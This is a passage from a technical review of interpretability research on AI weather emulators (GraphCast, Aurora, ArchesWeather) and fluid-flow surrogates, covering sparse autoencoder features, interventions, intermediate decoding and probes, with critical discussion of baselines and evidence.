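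The gap between 0.48 and 0.01 somewhat exaggerates the benefit of the autoencoder, because single coordinates are a weak baseline. A probe that combines all 512 numbers would be a better one, since it could also find a cyclone direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) presents a way to look for directions in GraphCast without a learned dictionary. It uses principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most.

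For atmospheric rivers, the best single neuron had an F1 score of 0.30, which was competitive with features from most of the autoencoders MacMillan and Ouellette tried. They suggest that this is because atmospheric rivers are closely related to the amount of vapour in the air. But wind also matters, because an atmospheric river's strength is its vapour transport, which, as Lam and colleagues explain, combines humidity with wind speed. In a storm that carried moist air from the Pacific to the western United States in February 2019, feature 1820 was active where the transport was strong, not simply wherever the air was moist.

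Later work on atmospheric rivers gives similar results. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mathai, Higgins and others (2026) found GraphCast features that track the intensity of atmospheric rivers and persist across layers. A feature that tracks intensity holds more information than a yes-or-no detector, and persistence makes it less likely that the feature is an artifact of one layer.

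No feature matched atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary high-pressure system diverts the weather around it. The best F1 score was 0.1. GraphCast may represent blocking across many features, or the sparse autoencoder may have missed it.

### Sea ice, deserts and the mesh

MacMillan and Ouellette also searched for features without using labels, by looking for regular cycles in feature activity. The features' average strength rose and fell in cycles of half a day, a day, half a year and a year. Some features that follow the sun were active in dry regions in the early morning, and another was active over rainforests during the day. Feature 655 appeared to follow the heating of deserts through the seasons. MacMillan and Ouellette based these descriptions on looking at maps, without a score such as F1.

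More surprisingly, two seasonal features are active over areas that grow and shrink during the year roughly in step with sea ice, one in the Arctic and the other around Antarctica. Sea ice is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast, so MacMillan and Ouellette conclude that the model must infer it from the weather. This would make sense, because ice insulates the air from the warmer water below and so affects the weather.

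The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. Many things at the poles have the same yearly cycle as the ice. In winter, air over ice is much colder than air over open water, so a feature that responds to very cold air near the surface would trace the edge of the ice without representing ice. Years with unusually little ice for the season could help separate these explanations, if the air temperature did not change in proportion. Intervening on the feature could then show whether it affects GraphCast's forecast as ice affects the weather, for example whether weakening the feature makes the forecast warmer for the air above.

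Other features have no apparent connection to the weather and follow the structure of the mesh. GraphCast's mesh starts as a 20-sided solid whose faces are divided into smaller triangles six times. The nodes from the early rounds keep their long-distance connections, so they receive messages from much farther away than their neighbours do. Some features, which MacMillan and Ouellette call "grid-locked", are active mainly at these nodes. The atmosphere has no such special points, so they considered these features undesirable for interpretation, but left open whether the features harm the forecast.

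### Comparison with an untrained network

A feature that matches the weather may reflect the input data more than anything GraphCast has learned. For example, any network that receives the temperature will have hidden states that vary with the time of day. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore trained another autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, but the 20 most active mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the 20 most active from the trained GraphCast looked more like weather.

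This comparison weakens the case for the sea-ice features, since features can show a seasonal cycle without training. It provides little evidence about the cyclone feature, because MacMillan and Ouellette compared the two sets of features by eye. A cyclone already stands out in the input as a patch of very low pressure and strong wind, and random weights might not erase it. Repeating the cyclone probe on the untrained network would show how much of the 0.48 score comes from learning.

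Work on language models suggests that such baselines matter. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models with up to 7 billion weights and on versions of the same models with random weights. A second language model described each feature, then used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In many cases, these predictions were about as good for the random models as for the trained ones. However, the random models' features mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while the trained models' features became more abstract in later layers.

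Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead. They kept its directions close to random starting values, or froze other parts of it. It still scored almost as well as a fully trained one on standard tests, including a test of editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). If the same is true for weather emulators, a plausible map and even a successful intervention would be weak evidence that the autoencoder has found GraphCast's own units of computation.

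### Strengthening Hurricane Ida

The cyclone feature might be no more than a side effect of the calculation, with no influence on the forecast. To find out, MacMillan and Ouellette changed its strength during a forecast of Hurricane Ida, starting at noon UTC on 28 August 2021, when the storm was beginning to intensify rapidly. At every step of a ten-day rollout, they paused GraphCast after layer 8, multiplied the feature's strength by 1 + γ and let the remaining layers continue. They also added back the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so the overall change was simply

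v_new = v + γ · α · w

where α is the strength of the cyclone feature and w its direction. With γ = 0, the forecast is exactly the normal one. Nodes where the feature is inactive do not change at all, so the intervention acts almost entirely on the storm.

MacMillan and Ouellette ran forecasts with the feature 5%, 10% and 50% weaker and stronger than normal. The stronger the feature, the faster the maximum wind and the lower the pressure at the centre. Ida followed roughly its usual path and died out over land in every run except the one with the feature 50% stronger, where the storm grew out of control and became unphysical. A likely reason is that each step strengthens a storm that the previous step has already strengthened, which raises α and makes the next change larger. They report that the other tropical cyclones they tried responded in a similar way.

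They then checked whether the altered storms still obeyed physics. The first check was conservation of mass. Where air flows together horizontally, it has to escape vertically:

∇·v + ∂ω/∂p = 0

Here v is the horizontal wind, ω the vertical motion and p the pressure. The second was hydrostatic balance, in which the pressure at each height supports the weight of the air above:

∂p/∂z = −ρg

where ρ is the density of the air. Both held approximately in most of the altered forecasts. Neither can hold perfectly, because ERA5 itself departs slightly from hydrostatic balance and the strong vertical motion in a hurricane disturbs it further.

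Gradient-wind balance is a more specific check for a hurricane. Air circling the eye tends to fly outwards, and the pressure difference between the edge and the centre holds it in:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the eye, V the speed of the circling wind and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. At Ida's latitude and 100 km from the eye, a wind of 40 m/s requires the surface to slope by about 1.9 metres per kilometre, and a wind of 48 m/s requires 2.7. So if the intervention increases the wind by 20%, the slope has to increase by 40%, and an emulator that scaled both by the same factor would not satisfy the equation. For moderate changes, GraphCast's wind closely matched the value calculated from its own pressure field.

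MacMillan and Ouellette are unsure how to interpret this success. It could mean that the feature represents a cyclone as a whole, including the relationship between its wind and pressure. But layers 9 to 16, which come after the intervention, have learned to produce realistic weather and might restore the balance after almost any disturbance. Language models show a similar effect called self-repair, in which later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones. If the later layers of GraphCast restore the balance, the check describes the model in general and reveals little about feature 3243. One control would be to push the same nodes by the same amount in a random direction. If the storm stayed balanced but did not strengthen, the balance would come from the later layers and only the strengthening from the feature.

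### Other features that change the forecast

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same autoencoder for a wider set of interventions, with controls. They chose one feature that tends to be active where air rises strongly, as in deep convection, and another that is active where the wind rotates near the surface. A cyclone needs both conditions to intensify. In forecasts of seven rapidly intensifying storms, they reduced each feature to its normal strength for the place and season. The predicted fall in pressure shrank by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the rotation feature. Reducing other features that are active about as often worldwide shrank it by less than 0.1 hPa.

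That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. Inside the storms, the control features had only about 2% of the strength of the convection features, so there was little to remove. Random directions with the same strength at each node are a better control, but Gu and Last ran that control only for convection.

GraphCast usually underestimates how quickly such storms deepen, so Gu and Last also amplified the two features to see whether the forecasts improved. With the best setting for each storm, the error in central pressure fell by a median of 51% for convection and 42% for rotation. These settings require knowing the outcome. When Gu and Last chose the setting from the other six storms, the results were quite different:

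| Forecast | Median pressure error |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | 6.4 hPa |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 hPa |
| Rotation feature amplified | 2.5 hPa |
| Average error of the other six storms subtracted | 2.3 hPa |

The last row is a standard statistical correction that needs no knowledge of the network. It changes only the reported pressure, whereas amplifying a feature changes the whole storm. The convection feature did badly because the best setting varies widely between storms. Tripling its excess strength cut the error by 75% for Hurricane Michael but more than tripled it for Typhoon Haishen. All these errors are relative to ERA5, whose central pressures for the seven storms are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements.

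To identify grid-locked features reliably, Gu and Last shifted all the weather east or west by up to 270 degrees and looked for features that stayed at the same mesh nodes. They found six. Removing one of these, which has no meteorological meaning, raised the global error of a two-day forecast of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature that covers a similar area but follows the land made almost no difference.

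Gu and Last suggest that the grid-locked features may help carry local information around the globe through the long-distance connections. In a first test, removing one hardly changed the effect of amplifying the rotation feature, which does not support this idea. A simpler possibility is that later layers have adapted to the constant presence of a grid-locked feature, which is active at the same nodes in all weather, so setting it to zero gives them hidden states they have never received. Masking inputs causes the same problem for attribution maps. Setting the feature to its average strength would show whether GraphCast's forecasts depend on how the feature varies or only on its presence. Most of the other grid-locked features had smaller effects.

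### Five autoencoders, five dictionaries

All these results come from one autoencoder. The Rashomon effect applies to autoencoders too, so a second one trained on the same data may have a different dictionary that works equally well. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that only 30% of the features in a large language model's dictionary were shared between runs with different random starting weights. TopK autoencoders depended more on the starting weights than other types did.

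Liu and colleagues repeated the sparse autoencoder training five times at layer 8 of GraphCast, again with 4,096 features and 32 active ones. They compared the features with records of 205 cyclones at 2,115 time steps in 2018 and 2019. At each step, they calculated an F1 score for position, counting every node where a feature was active at all. For intensity, they compared the feature's peak strength with the storm's lowest pressure. They also checked whether the feature was strongest where the pressure was furthest below normal.

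In the first run, feature 613 had a median F1 score of 0.512, and the next three features had 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154. In the other runs, the best feature scored lower, as low as 0.345. The best feature's lead over the second ranged from 0.308 to 0.027, so in at least one run no single feature stood out as the cyclone feature. In one run, different features best matched the storms' position and their pressure pattern.

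What recurred, according to Liu and colleagues, was the way in which the information is spread over features. They measured this with an effective number of features:

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score. If four features have equal scores, N is 4, and if one has the whole score, N is 1. For the four scores above, the shares are 0.49, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.15, which gives N = 3.1. Over the five runs, N ranged from 3.1 to 3.9 for position and from 1.2 to 2.9 for the pressure pattern. Position was thus always spread over several features, some of which also matched the pressure pattern.

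This recurrence is rather weak. N must lie between 1 and 4 for any group of four features, and picking the four with the highest position scores makes a high N for position likely. Liu and colleagues also point out that the overlap may come from the storms themselves, because a cyclone's position and its low pressure coincide in the real atmosphere. They did not separate this possibility from the way GraphCast encodes cyclones or from the effects of the autoencoder. Their autoencoder settings matter too, since MacMillan and Ouellette had found that dictionaries of 2,048 or 4,096 features gave the best cyclone features, possibly because larger ones split cyclones into regional types.

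Features might change while something more general stays the same, because different sets of directions can span the same subspace. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2. Many features reappeared in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none. But the unstable features of different runs lay in much the same subspace, meaning that combinations of one run's directions could largely reproduce another's. Similarly, a map with axes pointing north and east can describe the same places as one with axes pointing north-east and south-east, using different coordinates. The unstable features also mattered less for GPT-2's predictions than the stable ones.

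It is not yet clear whether GraphCast's five leading cyclone features are nearly the same direction, learned with varying precision, or five different directions. Liu and colleagues compared the features' scores but not their directions. Measuring the angles between the directions would answer this.

The most interesting result is that from layer 8 onwards, the features matched the cyclones' positions six hours later better than their current positions. The researchers trained five autoencoders at each of the 16 layers, picked the feature from each that best matched the current positions, and compared the same feature strengths with the later positions. Up to layer 7, the features matched the current positions at least as well as the later ones. From layer 9, they also matched the later pressure pattern better than the current one. There was little change for intensity.

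This fits GraphCast's task of predicting six hours ahead, and a separate study that decodes the layers into weather maps found a similar gradual progression. The evidence is fairly strong because the features were chosen by how well they match the present, which should bias the result towards the present. The shift is small in absolute terms, since a storm moving at 20 km/h travels 120 km in six hours, about the distance between neighbouring mesh nodes.

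### What a feature's name establishes

The match between feature 3243 and recorded storms shows that layer 8 contains information about cyclones that a two-parameter probe can read. As with any probe, this does not show whether GraphCast uses the information, and Liu and colleagues say the same of their own features. A feature's high score is also a poor guide to its influence on the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes this point for language models, where the feature most strongly associated with a behaviour need not be the one whose removal changes that behaviour most.

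The Ida experiment gives stronger evidence that the name is faithful, because it shows that later layers respond to this direction by strengthening the storm. But a response to an artificial push does not prove that GraphCast normally forecasts intensification this way, since it may rely mostly on other directions. It also does not prove physical consistency, since GraphCast still underestimates how quickly storms like Ida deepen.

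The name may also be too specific. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the possibility that a supposed hurricane feature merely detects strong rotation in the wind. In the tropics, hurricanes and strong rotation nearly always occur together, so the probe cannot easily distinguish them. Winter storms over the North Atlantic also rotate strongly, but they draw their energy from temperature contrasts instead of warm water. If feature 3243 is also active in those storms, "rotation" would be a better name for it. If it stays inactive, the case for "cyclone" would be much stronger.

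## GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather: following a forecast through the layers

A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state into parts that differ from one training run to the next. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Matthias Beylich and colleagues at LMU Munich used a more direct method to see how a forecast takes shape between input and output. They turned intermediate hidden states from GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather into weather maps, using the part of each emulator that normally produces the finished forecast.

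### Encoder, processor and decoder

Aurora and ArchesWeather have the same three parts as GraphCast. An encoder turns the weather into one vector for each place, a processor updates the vectors in a series of blocks that exchange information between places, and a decoder turns the result back into weather.

Each block adds to the existing vectors instead of replacing them, a design known as a residual network:

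Xᵢ₊₁ = Xᵢ + Fᵢ(Xᵢ)

Xᵢ is the hidden state after i blocks, and Fᵢ is the update that the next block computes from it and adds to it. The final state is the encoder's output plus the sum of all updates. For example, if the encoder produces 3 and three blocks add 4, 2 and 1, the running total goes from 3 to 7, 9 and 10. This suggests that one could read a rough forecast from the hidden state before the last block.

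| | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor blocks | 16 | 48 | 32 |
| Weights | 36.7 million | 1.3 billion | 89 million |
| Grid spacing | 0.25° | 0.25° | 1.5° |
| Forecast step | 6 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |

Every block in GraphCast passes messages over the same mesh. Aurora and ArchesWeather use attention within shifting windows, and their processors work in stages. The processors merge neighbouring places into a coarser grid, process it, and then restore the finer grid. Skip connections carry the early fine-grid vectors past the coarse stages so that detail isn't lost.

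### Translating an unfinished hidden state

The simplest way to read an early forecast is to send Xᵢ straight to the decoder, as if all later updates were zero. Language-model researchers call this the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it often fails because the later updates do not average to zero, and the decoder is fitted to a total that includes them. It can also fail because different layers may store the same quantity in different coordinates.

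Imagine a hidden state of two numbers. The decoder subtracts 5 from the first number to get the change in pressure, and reads the second as the change in humidity. An early layer stores the change in humidity first and the change in pressure second, without the extra 5. If pressure rises by 3 and humidity by 1, the early state is (1, 3). The decoder would read this as pressure falling by 4 and humidity rising by 3. Swapping the numbers and adding 5 to the first gives (8, 1), which the decoder reads correctly.

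Belrose and colleagues trained a correction of this kind for each layer and called it a translator. Beylich and colleagues did the same for weather:

forecast after i blocks = decoder(Wᵢ · Xᵢ + bᵢ)

The matrix Wᵢ changes the coordinates, and the vector bᵢ adds the missing average. Together they form an affine map, which is the same everywhere on the globe. The researchers trained GraphCast's translators on hidden states from 1,170 forecasts for 2020, reducing the squared difference between each translated state and the final state of the same forecast. In the coarse stages of Aurora and ArchesWeather, they used two or three translators in a row, with the emulator's own upsampling blocks and skip connections between them. A single translator that bypassed these connections did worse.

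Direct decoding had a larger error at every depth in all three emulators. Its maps also contained traces of the mesh or the attention windows, and some values were impossibly large, particularly in the early layers.

### A forecast before the first block

Beylich and colleagues decoded 48 forecasts from 2020 after every block and compared them with ERA5. They divided the squared error by that of a persistence forecast, which assumes the weather will not change. A score of 1 means the decoded forecast is no more accurate than persistence.

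The overall error fell with every block, except for a slight rise at the end of Aurora's first stage. The decline was roughly linear in GraphCast and Aurora, while ArchesWeather's error fell most in its last four blocks, where the model recombines the coarse and fine vectors. Pressure forecasts improved early, and humidity forecasts improved mostly in the final layers.

More surprisingly, with the processor skipped entirely, the error for most variables was already down to 30–70% of the persistence error in GraphCast, 50–85% in Aurora and 60–80% in ArchesWeather. No single block reduced the error by as much. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, the changes predicted without the processor had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the full forecast in GraphCast and 0.61 in the other two models. The maps showed the large mid-latitude waves, correctly shifted downstream.

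This can work before the mesh nodes have exchanged any information because the encoder receives two successive states and combines the grid points around each node, which is enough to estimate how the weather is moving. If a pressure surface rises towards the east by 10 metres per 100 km and has dropped by 20 metres at one place in six hours, the simplest explanation is that the pattern has moved 200 km east, and it will probably keep moving. The emulators also receive the position and the time of day, which helps with daily cycles. For air temperature near the ground, the correlation with the full forecast was 0.94 in GraphCast but about 0.45 in the other two. Beylich and colleagues suggest that GraphCast benefits from receiving incoming sunlight as an input.

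### How much of the forecast comes from the translator

A translator might do some forecasting itself, because it is trained to predict the final hidden state, which contains the finished forecast. Suppose an early state contains only the present pressure of 1000 hPa and the earlier pressure of 1004 hPa. If trends usually continue, the translator can learn to calculate 2 × 1000 − 1004 = 996. The decoded map would then show falling pressure, even though the emulator had not yet predicted it.

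The comparison with direct decoding does not rule this out. Direct decoding adds nothing to the emulator, so any skill it showed would be the emulator's own, but its poor results may only mean that the coordinates did not match those the decoder uses. Translated decoding could do better because it corrects the coordinates, because it adds skill, or both.

Beylich and colleagues also found that translation made hidden states from different layers much more alike. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* reports that some translated patterns in GraphCast after block 4 already resemble those after block 16. Both results would be expected if the layers hold the same information in different coordinates. However, training pushes every translated state towards the final one, so some resemblance would appear anyway. Beylich and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure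 is not conclusive, because a few directions with large variations can dominate it.

A translator can add only so much, because it cannot move information from one place to another and it applies the same formula in a hurricane as in a calm desert. Belrose and colleagues also point out that a translator is trained to match the model's own output instead of the true answers, so training does not reward it for learning facts that the model lacks. This is a good argument, but a translator could still learn to predict what later blocks would compute.

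Belrose and colleagues also tested whether a language model uses the same information as the translator. They found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the translated output, removed each one and ran the rest of the model. In one layer of a model with 410 million weights, a direction's influence on the translated output had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the real output. Beylich and colleagues report no such test for weather emulators. Another useful test would be to train the same kind of affine map directly on the raw weather around each node. If that map reached a similar error, it would mean that GraphCast's encoder contributes little to the forecast "before the first block".

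The evidence for improvement from block to block is stronger. Every layer has the same kind of translator, so if the error falls after block 6, that block has probably produced something that an affine map could not extract from the previous state. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the improvement, even though the 48 test forecasts come from the same year as the training data, because each GraphCast translator has about 263,000 parameters and training used almost 48 million vectors. Work by Liu and colleagues, which did not use translators, also supports the improvement. They found that GraphCast's cyclone features shift from the storm's present position towards its later one in the deeper layers.

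### Large scales first

Beylich and colleagues isolated each block's contribution by subtracting the forecast decoded before the block from the one decoded after it. In an example over Europe and the North Atlantic, GraphCast's first blocks made broad, smooth changes of up to about 30 metres to the height of the 500 hPa surface, while late blocks made finer changes of about 4 metres.

They summarised the size of the patterns by an average wavenumber:

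centroid = Σ ℓ·P(ℓ) / Σ P(ℓ)

The wavenumber ℓ is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, and P(ℓ) is the strength of the change at that wavenumber. A centroid of 13 corresponds to a wavelength of about 3,100 km, and a centroid of 71 to about 560 km.

| Emulator | 500 hPa surface, first change → last | Wind near the ground, first change → last |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 13 → 71 | 50 → 69 |
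| Aurora | 27 → 107 | 72 → 357 |
| ArchesWeather | 12 → 25 | 18 → 37 |

The first change is made without any processor block. All three emulators move from large scales to small ones, though not always smoothly. Aurora returns to larger scales when it enters its coarsest stage, so its architecture clearly affects the order. GraphCast is better evidence that training alone can produce this order, because all its blocks use the same mesh with the same long and short connections.

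The likely reason is that most of the variation in the atmosphere is at large scales, so correcting those first reduces the error fastest. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, propose a more ambitious explanation. They treat each node's hidden vector as a particle's position, and the sequence of blocks as time. They suggest that the particles move downhill towards the minimum of a learned "free energy" and slow down as they approach it, which would make the largest changes come first.

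The observed order is only weak support for this hypothesis, because any network that removes its largest errors first would also show it. In workshop slides, Craig and colleagues mark the step from the networks' training to downhill motion as not rigorous. They also give a preliminary comparison of which weather situations GraphCast and Aurora represent as similar. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the two emulators scored about 0.8 in the tropics and 0.5 in the mid-latitude winter. The emulators may have found a common description of the atmosphere, as Craig and colleagues suggest, or they may agree because both learned from ERA5.

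### When wind and pressure come into balance

Beylich and colleagues also used the decoded maps to find out at which depth the forecast reaches geostrophic balance. They divided the average speed of the unbalanced part of the wind by that of the balanced part:

r = mean‖u_unbalanced‖ / mean‖u_balanced‖

The balanced part is the wind implied by the pressure field. The value of r was calculated separately for large scales (up to wavenumber 20) and smaller scales.

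At large scales, r was at most 0.2 from the earliest layers onward in GraphCast and Aurora. In ArchesWeather it started at 0.3 and fell to 0.2 only in the final stage. At small scales, r fell by about 30% during processing and ended close to the value for ERA5. This matches the order in which the models build a forecast. The large patterns are present from the start, and the blocks gradually add and refine the small ones.

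Beylich and colleagues conclude that large-scale balance is intrinsic to the forecast and not a later correction. But some of the early balance could come from the decoder, which has learned to produce realistic weather, and from the translator, which gives the decoder states that resemble finished ones. The altered forecasts of Hurricane Ida present the same difficulty, since GraphCast's later layers may have restored the balance. The decline in r at small scales is harder to explain this way, because the decoder is the same at every depth.

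### What the decoded maps leave out

A decoded map shows what a block changed but not how it calculated the change. If block 2 strengthens the wind along a front south of Greenland, it might have used the temperature contrast across the front, the pressure upstream or a pattern it learned for that region, and any of these could produce the same map. Finding out which it used requires gradients, interventions on the hidden state or an analysis of the block's weights.

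The maps can also miss a block's contribution to the forecast. A block might calculate a quantity, such as the extent of sea ice, that a later block needs but the decoder ignores. The decoded forecast would not change until the later block used that quantity, so the earlier block would appear to have done nothing. In slides on the method, Beylich and colleagues note that it gives no direct access to interpretable features in the hidden states, and they list sparse autoencoders among the next steps.

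### Seasons and storms in Aurora

Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, examined Aurora's hidden states without decoding them into a forecast. They used a smaller version of the model and took the hidden states from the coarsest point of its processor. For each date in 2005, they summarised the states over the United States by the average and spread of each number, then calculated the principal components of these summaries.

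The first component accounted for 24.1% of the variance and followed the seasons, with winter and summer at opposite ends. It hardly changed when the researchers resampled the dates, so the pattern is stable. Aurora may not have had to learn it, however, because summer and winter already differ greatly in the input temperatures, and the features of an untrained GraphCast also have a seasonal cycle. Kasteleyn and Lucic did not test an untrained Aurora.

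Storms did not form a separate cluster. The researchers compared 17 cases with winds of at least 24 m/s somewhere in the region and 30 calm cases with winds of at most 15 m/s. Along the line connecting the two group averages, the groups differed but overlapped. Aurora may still represent storms. A hurricane covers a small part of the United States, so averaging over the whole region dilutes its effect. Principal components also mainly capture whatever varies most, which is usually the season. MacMillan and Ouellette found their cyclone feature in GraphCast by examining each node separately.

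Kasteleyn and Lucic also used the attribution method LRP to explain how Aurora represented the Great Storm of 1987 over Europe. The inputs with the highest relevance lay around the storm's centre and along its fronts. For a comparison date, 1 January 2020, the highest-relevance inputs followed fixed geography such as Scandinavia.

To test the map, they masked the 1% of pixels with the highest relevance in the North Atlantic sector. This produced a squared error of 53,000, which is 3.31 times the 16,000 produced by masking random pixels. The paper first describes this as error in the forecast of sea-level pressure, but later as error in the "latent reconstruction", which would be a property of the hidden states. If it is error in pressure, measured in pascals, the typical change was about 2.3 hPa for the most relevant pixels and 1.3 hPa for random ones.

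Random masking is a weak baseline because most random pixels fall in quiet weather. A map that only marked the storm would beat it, whether or not the map identified what Aurora uses. Masking the 1% of pixels with the strongest wind would be a fairer comparison. Also, if the test measured pressure, the map explains something other than what the researchers tested, because they started LRP from the hidden states over Europe rather than from the pressure forecast.

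They conclude that Aurora prioritises physically relevant features over geographical shortcuts. One storm is not enough to support so general a claim, and the map for the comparison date followed the geography, which counts against it.

### Reading known quantities from Aurora

In *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, Richards and Balan (2025) trained linear probes on the output of Aurora's encoder, before any processor block. The probes distinguished land from sea with 99.89% accuracy. Richards and Balan (2026) report in a later abstract, *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora's Encoder*, that the errors were mainly at coastlines. But a land–sea map is one of the encoder's inputs, so the result shows only that the encoder keeps this information.

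For heat in Europe, the probes detected 95% of the cases with temperatures above the 75th percentile but only 80% of those above the 99th. Richards and Balan take this as a sign that Aurora represents rare extremes less well. The lower detection rate could also be due to the probes, which had far fewer examples of extreme heat to learn from. Temperature is also an input to Aurora, so this test again mainly measures how much of the input information remains after encoding.

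The most informative probe was for the K-index, a measure of how likely thunderstorms are:

K = (T₈₅₀ − T₅₀₀) + D₈₅₀ − (T₇₀₀ − D₇₀₀)

T is the temperature and D the dew point, which indicates moisture, at the pressure levels given in hPa. Aurora does not receive this index as input, so the encoder's output must contain the temperature and moisture of several levels in a form that a linear probe can combine. The probes detected 98% of the places where the index exceeded 20 and 92% of those where it exceeded 35. All the data came from ten consecutive time steps in July 2024, so it is unclear whether the probes would work in winter or even in another week.

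Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes*, used much more data and chose quantities that Aurora neither receives nor predicts. They left Aurora unchanged and trained a small network for each new quantity on the processor's output, using data from 2002 to 2014. They tested the networks on 2020 and compared them with a version of Aurora retrained in full.

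| Quantity | Correlation, small network | Correlation, retrained Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Potential evaporation | 0.958 | 0.992 |
| Soil moisture | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Precipitation | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Runoff | 0.42 | 0.559 |

Lehmann and colleagues argue that physics explains the differences between quantities. Potential evaporation depends mostly on wind, temperature and pressure, all of which Aurora predicts, whereas runoff also depends on processes in the ground. In Siberia's Ob basin, where melting snow supplies much of the runoff, the retrained Aurora could predict runoff but the small network could not.

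The high correlation for soil moisture is less impressive than it looks, because deserts are always drier than rainforests and even a fixed map of average soil moisture would probably correlate well with the truth. The small network's predictions also changed too quickly, following the weather more closely than actual soil moisture does.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that Aurora's hidden states capture physical relationships between variables. But each small network has about 300,000 weights and can learn nonlinear relationships itself, so it could add skill of its own. For example, it might calculate evaporation from wind and temperature, needing only a good forecast of both from Aurora. Training the same network on Aurora's ordinary weather forecasts would show how much the hidden states add.

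## Fluid-flow surrogates: finding and altering vortices and equation terms

The flow past a cylinder is a simpler test case than the weather for studying what an emulator's hidden states contain. Above a certain speed, vortices break away from alternate sides of the cylinder and drift downstream in two staggered rows. This vortex shedding makes power lines hum in the wind. For a cylinder of width D in a flow of speed U, its frequency is

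f = St · U / D

The Strouhal number changes little from one flow to another. Samanta and Behera (2026), in *Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes*, found that it rose only from 0.213 to 0.232 while the Reynolds number rose from 300 to 800. A cylinder 1 cm wide in water flowing at 5 cm/s therefore sheds a vortex from each side about 1.1 times per second. Researchers can look for this frequency in an emulator's hidden states.

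Most of this work uses the emulator MeshGraphNets, which Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks*. Like GraphCast, it has an encoder, rounds of message passing and a decoder, but it works on the simulation's own mesh, an irregular net of points around the cylinder. Each point has a vector of 128 numbers, and the decoder turns the final vectors into the change in the flow over one time step. The network trains on single steps from 1,000 simulations with cylinders of various sizes and positions, and makes longer forecasts by rollout. It runs 10 to 100 times faster than the simulation.

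### Matching features to the wake

*Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders* (Hu and Liu, 2025) was the first paper to apply a sparse autoencoder to such an emulator. The autoencoder represents the 128 numbers at each node using a dictionary of 1,024 features. Hu and Liu ranked the features by how much their strength varied, added up the strengths of the top ones at each node, and marked the nodes with the highest totals. The top 20 nodes lay on the cylinder's surface. The top 85 also included nodes at the inlet, outlet and walls, and the top 300 filled the wake. Individual features were active in separate parts of the flow.

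Hu and Liu judged these matches by eye and interpreted the order of the nodes as a hierarchy of physical importance. In their one numerical comparison, they tested how well the features identified the 10% of nodes where the fluid rotates fastest. The features had an F1 score of 0.60. Ranking nodes by the length of their hidden vector, which needs no autoencoder, scored 0.55. Principal components scored 0.49 and random nodes 0.09.

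The lead over vector length is small, and it disappeared when Hu and Liu ranked the features by a different criterion. Fluid also rotates strongly in the thin layers along the cylinder and the walls, so the score can be high even if no feature detects vortices. The score is also calculated for a sum of many features, so it gives little evidence of what any one of them represents.

### The right vortices at the wrong time

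Emulators of wakes often predict the right vortices at the wrong time. In *A Mesh-Adaptive Hypergraph Neural Network for Unsteady Flow* (2025), the flow predicted for step 2,000 had an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.88 against the simulation at that step but 0.9996 against the simulation at step 1,992, so the emulator was eight steps late but otherwise almost perfect. Samanta and Behera found the same fault in a different type of emulator, where timing accounted for 97–98% of the rollout error.

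Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, tried to correct the timing by changing the features of a trained MeshGraphNets emulator, without retraining it. They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the emulator until the shedding was regular and recorded the features over about 120 frames.
2. They averaged each feature over all nodes and looked for pairs that oscillated at the same frequency, a quarter-cycle apart.
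3. They compressed each chosen feature into eight spatial patterns, each with a coefficient that varies over time.
4. They rotated the coefficients of the two features into each other by an angle Δφ(t), which could change slowly during the run.
5. They converted the altered features back into hidden states, let the emulator's decoder turn these into velocities, and adjusted Δφ(t) to bring the velocities closer to a target.

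One sine and one cosine show why a rotation shifts the timing. Let the two features be c = cos(ωt) and s = sin(ωt). The rotation gives

c′ = cos(Δφ)·c − sin(Δφ)·s = cos(ωt + Δφ)

s′ = sin(Δφ)·c + cos(Δφ)·s = sin(ωt + Δφ)

If a cycle lasts 24 frames, a shift of eight frames is a third of a cycle, or 120°. At frame 0 the pair is (1, 0), and rotating it by 120° gives (−0.5, 0.87), its values at frame 8. Doubling c would make it swing further without changing when it peaks. Clamping c to a fixed value would stop the oscillation.

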